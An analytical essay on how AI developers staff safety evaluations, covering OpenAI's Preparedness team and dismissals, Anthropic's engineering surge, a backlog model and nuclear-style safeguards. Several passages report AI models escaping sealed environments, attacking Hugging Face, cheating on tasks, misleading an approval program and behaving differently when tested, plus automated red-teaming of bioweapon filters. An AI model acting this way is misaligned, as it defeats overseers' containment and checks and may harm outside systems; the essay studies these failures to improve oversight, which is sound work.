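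### Whether OpenAI still had a Preparedness team

A company can change its permanent safety staff without hiring or dismissing anyone. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Constantin's updated article on the report, *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), quotes a spokesperson's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the leaders of work on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

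The two accounts agree that senior staff are in charge of separate subjects, and nobody seems to have lost a job. They differ over whether what remains is one team. Constantin concluded that no single team now had an overview of all the work, but had not yet heard from OpenAI, which says that Jain oversees all of it.

Some knowledge could be lost on either account, since Benkard suspected that Lockheed's workers lost know-how when they changed jobs within the company. But experts who keep working on the same subject under a different manager should lose very little. The greater risk is to work on questions that span subjects, such as whether a model that can break into computers could use that skill to obtain dangerous biological data. An outsider could judge the change better by comparing how many assessments of such questions OpenAI completed before and after July than by checking whether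 the team kept its name.

### Three dismissals

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its permanent safety staff: Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. The company said that they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose details or link the dismissals to the attack. OpenAI also denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or to speaking out, according to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*.

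The three give a different account. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which investigated the attack at the company's request. He says a manager told him, but not in writing, that he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, although his job included talking to METR. Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruitment and failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni says they lost their jobs for putting safety above the company's short-term interests. In a joint letter, the three deny leaking concerns about a new model to the press.

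No independent party has established which account is right, whereas at Millstone two investigations found that the dismissal of two contract workers was retaliation. The OpenAI researchers published their letter on 8 October, a week after the Wall Street Journal reported that they had gone. The letter therefore can't have been the reason for their dismissal, though they may have raised concerns inside the company earlier. A summary printed with Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026) reverses this order, which would suggest that OpenAI was punishing them for their accusations.

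Whatever the reason, OpenAI lost people who knew how it had investigated its worst incident. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent six days in its offices that summer, with Korbak as their contact. Their published report contains the findings but is less likely to include what Korbak knew about where to find records and whom to ask, which the next outside investigators will need. The loss would have been the same without any surge, so this is a case of ordinary turnover rather than decay after temporary staff leave.

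The dismissals may also have affected those who stayed. The letter describes current employees as "afraid to speak", though the dismissed staff who wrote it have an obvious interest in that view. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but it has not done so. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November with METR and three other outside assessors, but argues that the assessors' access falls short of what Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised.

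These assessors are themselves temporary workers. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly act against their developers' intentions and whether anyone would notice. The team will need time from the researchers and engineers who built the systems. Apollo will publish two reports, so much of what it learns should remain after it leaves. But it can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, so some of the team's most useful knowledge may leave with them.

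### What the companies have not published

No AI developer appears to publish how many safety evaluations are overdue or how many people work on safety each month. Anthropic is the most open about its surge, but its figures are not enough to compare the periods before, during and after it. The company flagged more than 10% of its environments in April but has not published the total number or the share that a similar review would flag today. The criteria have since changed, so a new percentage would be of little use for comparison unless reviewers also applied the old criteria.

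It is also unclear how many of the 150 engineers have returned to product work. Anthropic said that most teams had met the conditions for going back, but not that they had done so. Some engineers may have stayed in security by choice, and others may have moved a second time in the autumn. If a few did stay, the surge increased the permanent security staff, which a list of completed projects would not show.

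Outsiders may soon be better able to find out. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent assessors who are meant to have access similar to an employee's. They could count the environments waiting for review and ask the permanent staff whether they can keep up without the people on loan. Outsiders will learn the answers only if the evaluators are free to publish them.

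## What the evidence implies for safety-evaluation teams at AI developers

Until embedded evaluators publish such counts, outsiders have to judge safety work at AI developers partly by what happened at plants and inspectorates. That evidence applies only in part, because reassigned engineers are unlike agency mechanics and AI models change much faster than valves or coal mines.

### How far the industrial comparison holds

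A plant loses touch with most contractors when their contracts end. An engineer who goes back to product work at an AI developer is still an employee, so the safety team can ask them how a tool works, and executives can send them back in an emergency. This advantage over agency staff shrinks as systems change. For example, anyone who had last worked on Anthropic's training environments before the April 2026 rebuild would have returned to an unfamiliar system. Recalling an engineer also takes them away from a team with its own deadlines.

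The security changes that Anthropic's reassigned engineers made in spring can keep working after the engineers leave. For example, Anthropic now requires its internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate. This is like replacing a faulty pump, whereas a contractor's report on a valve is out of date by the time the next inspection is due. Such changes are the best reason to expect a surge to have more lasting effects at an AI developer than at a plant.

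New safeguards can also create work. Each time Anthropic's new software blocks an escape attempt, a person has to investigate the alert. Outside organisations test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic has asked them to verify that the environment is sealed before every evaluation and to have the model try to break out under close supervision. These precautions are sensible, but they mean the same staff will complete fewer tests.

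The biggest difference is in how the workload grows. American law sets how many times a year inspectors must visit each underground mine, so their workload grows only if mining does. An AI developer's workload grows with the number of training environments, the number of AI agents its staff use and the range of things each new model can do. Anthropic's security team gave growth as a reason for the spring effort, saying that security "had to scale with the environment rather than operate at a fixed capacity".

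Safety benchmarks for AI models, which are standard sets of test tasks, also become less useful as models improve, whereas a gauge measures the thickness of a vessel's wall equally well on every visit. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, note that researchers have to choose new benchmark tasks for more capable models because the old ones are too easy. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in autumn 2026, raised another concern, reported in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. A model may recognise that it is being tested, behave well, and then behave differently in real use. A team could therefore complete every test on its list and know less about its newest model than it knew about the last one. A backlog count would not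 show this, because it leaves out tests that nobody has written yet.

Overdue AI checks can also leave the backlog without being done. A training environment may still be unchecked when a model learns from it, and once the training run ends, staff may drop the check as pointless. The backlog then shrinks, although any flaw in the environment has already had its effect. A late valve inspection, by contrast, can still find the fault because the valve is still there.

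### When new work grows every month

Suppose a developer's permanent safety staff can complete 100 checks a month, 100 fall due each month, and 500 are overdue. The number falling due then starts to grow by 5% a month. For six months, engineers from other teams double the number of checks completed. In that time, 714 more checks fall due and the combined staff complete 1,200, which leaves 14 overdue.

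In the sixth month, 134 checks arrived, but the permanent staff can complete only 100 a month. A manager would probably call the engineers' work a success and send them back at that point, and the backlog would pass 500 again eight months later, in month 14. If the inflow had stayed at 100 a month, the engineers would have cleared the backlog in five months, and it would not have returned.

The surge still helped, since without it 1,158 checks would have been overdue in month 14 instead of 558. But it couldn't close the gap between inflow and the core staff's capacity, and that gap widened throughout. The table compares some ways of dealing with it.

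| What changes | When the backlog passes 500 again |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Month 14 |
| The core's capacity grows by 5% a month once the engineers have left | Month 17 |
| Half of the extra capacity stays for good | Month 19 |
| Inflow stops growing when the engineers leave | Month 21 |
| Software takes over 40% of checks when the engineers leave | Month 23 |
| The core's capacity grows by 5% a month from the start of the surge | Never |

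As long as inflow keeps growing, a single improvement of any size only delays the shortfall's return. Software that takes over 40% of checks cuts the core's workload to its level about ten months earlier, so ten months of growth cancel the gain. Expanding the core works, but only if it begins early. A core that starts growing after the engineers leave is already 34 checks a month behind, and that gap then grows at the same rate as inflow.

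The 5% monthly growth in inflow is an assumed figure, and no AI developer appears to publish the true rate. It compounds to about 80% a year, which may be too high for some kinds of check and too low for others. At 1% a month, the backlog would return much more slowly with the same core staff, and keeping a few of the engineers would delay it for years. A developer that wants to know whether the gains from a surge will last should therefore measure how fast its inflow is growing before deciding how many people to move.

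### AI in place of human reviewers

Few teams could recruit and train 80% more people every year, so developers have a strong reason to automate. In the October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic reports an automated system for *red-teaming*, or attacking one's own safeguards to find weaknesses. The company compared it with its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find ways past the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. Across 24 combinations of eight test questions and three generations of filters, the automated system beat the best human attempt in 23 and equalled it in one. It took one to two days, whereas the bounties ran for weeks or months.

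This comparison is the most relevant evidence that AI can do some of a safety-evaluation team's work, because the task is close to what such a team does every day. But Anthropic made the comparison itself and had not yet published the details. Success at this task is also easy to recognise, because an attack either gets past the filter and produces a dangerous answer or it doesn't.

Chen and colleagues, whose study came partly from Anthropic, had AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception and complying with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, try it on a small model for about half an hour, and submit the result to a separate program for scoring. For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark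 the agents had never seen.

Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the behaviours. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, excluding training hardware, while the study paid the researchers $150 an hour. Running all five agents for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, compared with up to $1,200 for one person's idea.

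Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents had a large advantage. Each researcher submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, whereas the agents tried about 150 scored methods and kept the best, so luck inflated their result. The study is good evidence that agents can search cheaply through many possible fixes for a problem that people can already measure. Chen and colleagues claim no more than that, and they suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks and refine what the agents find. The agents have no score to improve when a failure is new or rare and has no benchmark.

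Automated checking still leaves work for people. At Anthropic, a person had to judge each environment that the software flagged. Suppose software makes the first pass over every check in the example above and refers one in ten to a person. If a referred case takes as long as an ordinary check, the core's work falls by 90% and, growing at 5% a month, takes almost four years to return to its earlier level. If the referred cases are harder and take three times as long, the core's work falls by 70% and the relief lasts about two years. Even the smaller reduction is far better than what the surge achieved, provided the software misses little that matters.

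*Automated alignment is harder than you think* disputes that condition. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguish tasks with clear criteria for success from those on which human judgement is unreliable, such as deciding what a set of test results implies about how a model will behave in use. Developers train AI agents partly on human approval, and on the second kind of task this training tends to remove only the mistakes people notice. The agents' reports could then be convincing but wrong, even if no agent meant to deceive anyone.

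Bowkis and colleagues also warn that copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. This would undermine estimates of missed faults based on the overlap between two inspectors' findings, because two copies that found the same flawed environments would seem to have missed none. A human reviewer might be a more useful second check than another copy, even if the human found fewer flaws, just as a newcomer can be the more useful second inspector at a plant.

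The argument is conceptual and concerns future systems more than present ones, but there is some evidence of the behaviour it describes. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a better score by chance, and in eight it tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks. An overdue check that nobody knows how to do properly may be more like those tasks than like a benchmark.

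The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues cite the earlier paper and describe their own tasks as comparatively safe to automate, because benchmarks chosen beforehand show whether a fix works. Both papers therefore support automating work with measurable results and having people make the judgements.

That division depends on having people who can still judge. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that replacing staff with AI hides a loss of skill at first and later causes one. Plausible output persuades managers that they need fewer people, so they hire fewer juniors, and eventually nobody has the experience to check the output. Rohde presents no new data, and the paper's most concrete support is a 2025 trial by METR, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. AI tools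 have improved a lot since then, so the 19% is a poor guide to current productivity. The programmers' misjudgement of their own speed is more relevant, because a team needs to know whether its tools help in order to know whether its capacity has grown.

Loss of skill is plausible for safety reviewers in particular. Junior staff usually learn on routine cases, so if software handles all of those, a new reviewer's first case will be a hard one. In 2026, Anthropic's reviewers were already dismissing some correct warnings as false alarms. This could mean they needed more practice, or that the software was already better than them at spotting flaws. A developer could find out by giving reviewers a random sample of cases the software had passed, mixed with some known to be flawed, and recording what they caught. This would take staff time every month, but it would keep reviewers in practice and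 measure both their mistakes and the software's.

### When to send the engineers back

In the example, a rule that ended the surge once fewer than 20 checks were overdue would have sent the engineers back in month six, when the permanent staff had only three-quarters of the capacity they needed. A better rule would end the surge only after the permanent staff had completed at least as many checks as arrived in each of three consecutive months, with the engineers available but not helping. The rule should also include a margin for growth, because to keep up in month 18 the permanent staff would need capacity for about 240 checks a month, through more people, better tools or both.

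The main drawback is that the engineers' own teams wait longer to get them back. The wait could be indefinite, since a core safety team that isn't growing will never pass the test. Managers would then be tempted to lower the standard or count easier checks. But they would at least learn from the failure, while the engineers were still there to help, that the company had a permanent shortage of safety staff.

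Anthropic has come closest to this measure with the exit criteria for its spring surge, but it has not published them. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that the company later promised to delay training further if safety work is going too slowly. That promise covers when training starts rather than when staff return.

### A core that managers can't borrow from

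Britain's nuclear baseline offers a model for protecting permanent staff. An AI developer could list the roles it needs to test models, vet environments and respond to alerts, name the people who fill them, and require a senior safety officer's consent before anyone moves to other work. The list would have to change with the workload. If each person completes ten checks a month, a core of ten people is enough at the start of the example, but the developer would need 18 after a year. Britain's nuclear regulator expects a baseline to be reviewed at least once a year, but a list reviewed only that often would be badly out of date by the time of the review.

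Such a rule costs money in quiet months and makes it harder to send people where they are most useful. For example, according to its roadmap, Anthropic postponed the first phase of its long-range security research in May 2026, from 15 May to 30 September, to put the resources into a broad programme of smaller security improvements. It judged that the improvements would do more for safety, and may well have been right. A rule that let people move between safety projects, but not out of safety work, would have allowed this, whereas a rule that fixed every safety employee in one post would have prevented it.

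Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a minimum number of safety staff or a list of protected roles. Anthropic's roadmap sets goals such as having central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027, with AI to search them for signs of trouble. The roadmap does not specify how many people will be available to follow up on what the AI finds.

### Fewer new checks

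Unlike a plant, whose valves keep ageing, an AI developer can stop making things that need checking. If it stopped completely for six weeks, the core team in the example could complete 150 overdue checks without extra staff. In practice the reduction is smaller. Anthropic is delaying its next large training run but continuing smaller research projects, which presumably need some vetting too.

A pause that recurs with every model could slow the growth in inflow. Suppose a developer produces a frontier model every four months, and each one raises inflow by about 22%, equivalent to 5% a month. If a 14-day wait delayed the next model by the full two weeks, growth would fall to about 4.5% a month. A 60-day wait, the shortest Amodei wants the law to require, would cut it to about 3.3%. The real effect would probably be smaller, since Anthropic's rule only stops staff from using the new model for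 research that makes future models more capable, and they can still use older models for that research.

Developers have adopted this measure more fully than the other three, and its drawbacks are the easiest to see. Amodei referred to "costly delays", according to Scripps News, and told readers that six weeks matters in the industry. Mathur reports that only a few months often separate the leading American companies. Anthropic also warned investors, in the prospectus for its November stock market listing, that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

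That essay is sceptical of the delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and the company alone decides when it is ready. The prospectus had mentioned a delay of more than a month in October, before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. Tech Trenches accepts that some delay happened, because a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences. An outsider still can't tell whether the company used the time to reduce a backlog.

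Dropping checks that find nothing is a cheaper way to cut the workload. Anthropic used to check whether a representative sample of its training data and rewards matched the principles it has written for Claude. Staff found nothing that other reviews had missed, so the company stopped running the check routinely. When staff repeated it on another sample, they again flagged nothing. Announcing and explaining such a decision is better practice than quietly removing a check. A check that finds nothing in one generation of models might find something in the next, so it is worth repeating occasionally.

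### Outsiders who stay

Embedded evaluators could provide standing capacity that a developer's managers can't reassign. Amodei committed Anthropic to the arrangement in September 2026 and reported in November that work with them had begun. OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside assessors. Anthropic set itself a deadline of 15 December to publish a proposal on how governments could support such evaluators, including who pays them, what access they need and how to protect their independence. These questions were therefore still open after the first evaluators had started.

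Evaluators would help mainly by checking the staff's work and reporting whether the core staff can keep up; they would not clear much of a backlog themselves. This work takes up staff time, as Parsons's review did at Millstone. Evaluators with access similar to an employee's also learn a company's secrets, which limits what they can publish and gives the company a reason to restrict them.

Outside specialists may be scarce when several AI developers need them at once. In August 2026, METR published its investigation of the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, and Anthropic was planning to have METR review Anthropic's own incidents. A small group of specialists can serve several developers if those developers need help at different times. If a new kind of failure affects the whole industry at once, each developer will have to rely mostly on its own staff.

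### Running AI developers like nuclear plants

In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson argued that AI developers should run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported on the essay on 3 October. Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the drafting of its current framework for catastrophic risks and oversaw safety reports for 12 major launches.

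Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes Robinson's description of "perpetual sprints" at OpenAI. The company relies on "iterative deployment", releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. Robinson argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which become less tolerable as models become more capable. The approach also suits surge staffing, because each failure prompts a new burst of effort.

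Robinson also said that, as far as he knew, none of his colleagues at OpenAI had ever had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes a reply from Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct". Achiam thought that practices good enough for the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents.

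OpenAI's reply was more defensive. According to The Indian Express, a spokesperson said the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. OpenAI had paused training in September. But pausing after something has gone wrong is part of the pattern Robinson criticised, and the statement did not address his point about expertise.

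Three safeguards that each miss one escape attempt in ten will together miss only one in a thousand, provided their failures are unrelated. But the three may be little better than one if the same mistake disables them all, or if they all rely on the same model to notice trouble. Extra safeguards also need people to maintain and test them, so a developer that copied nuclear practice without hiring would add to its own incoming work. Nuclear plants have backlogs too, and one reactor at Millstone had 7,097 postponed items.

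The strongest objection to the comparison is that people understand reactors much better than they understand AI models. At Millstone, outside engineers could compare each safety system with a written design and list the differences. No written design specifies how a large AI model will behave in every situation, so an inspector has much less to compare it with. A nuclear baseline also depends on the operator knowing which jobs matter for safety, whereas an AI developer may not know that a job matters until a model does something unexpected.

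Robinson accepts much of this. He called alignment a science problem rather than an engineering problem, because "we don't know how" to solve it, and he wanted new science before anyone built significantly more capable systems. According to C5N's *Renunció otro especialista en seguridad de OpenAI*, he also conceded that he was still working out how to put his proposal into practice. thezvi agrees with his criticism of OpenAI but argues that even the culture Robinson wants would be inadequate for AI far more capable than people. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi similarly criticizes Amodei for assuming that running a company very well, with moderate caution, can make the risk acceptable.

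Anthropic's July incidents involved both kinds of problem. The internet connection was an ordinary error that a second check could have caught. The company also identified two failures in the models' behaviour: they may have explained away evidence that the systems they had reached were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. No staffing rule would have corrected those tendencies, but a properly sealed environment would probably have prevented the intrusions. Teams can contain a model without fully understanding it, which is a good reason to adopt the nuclear industry's habits now. But containment becomes less dependable as models improve. In the same month, OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw.
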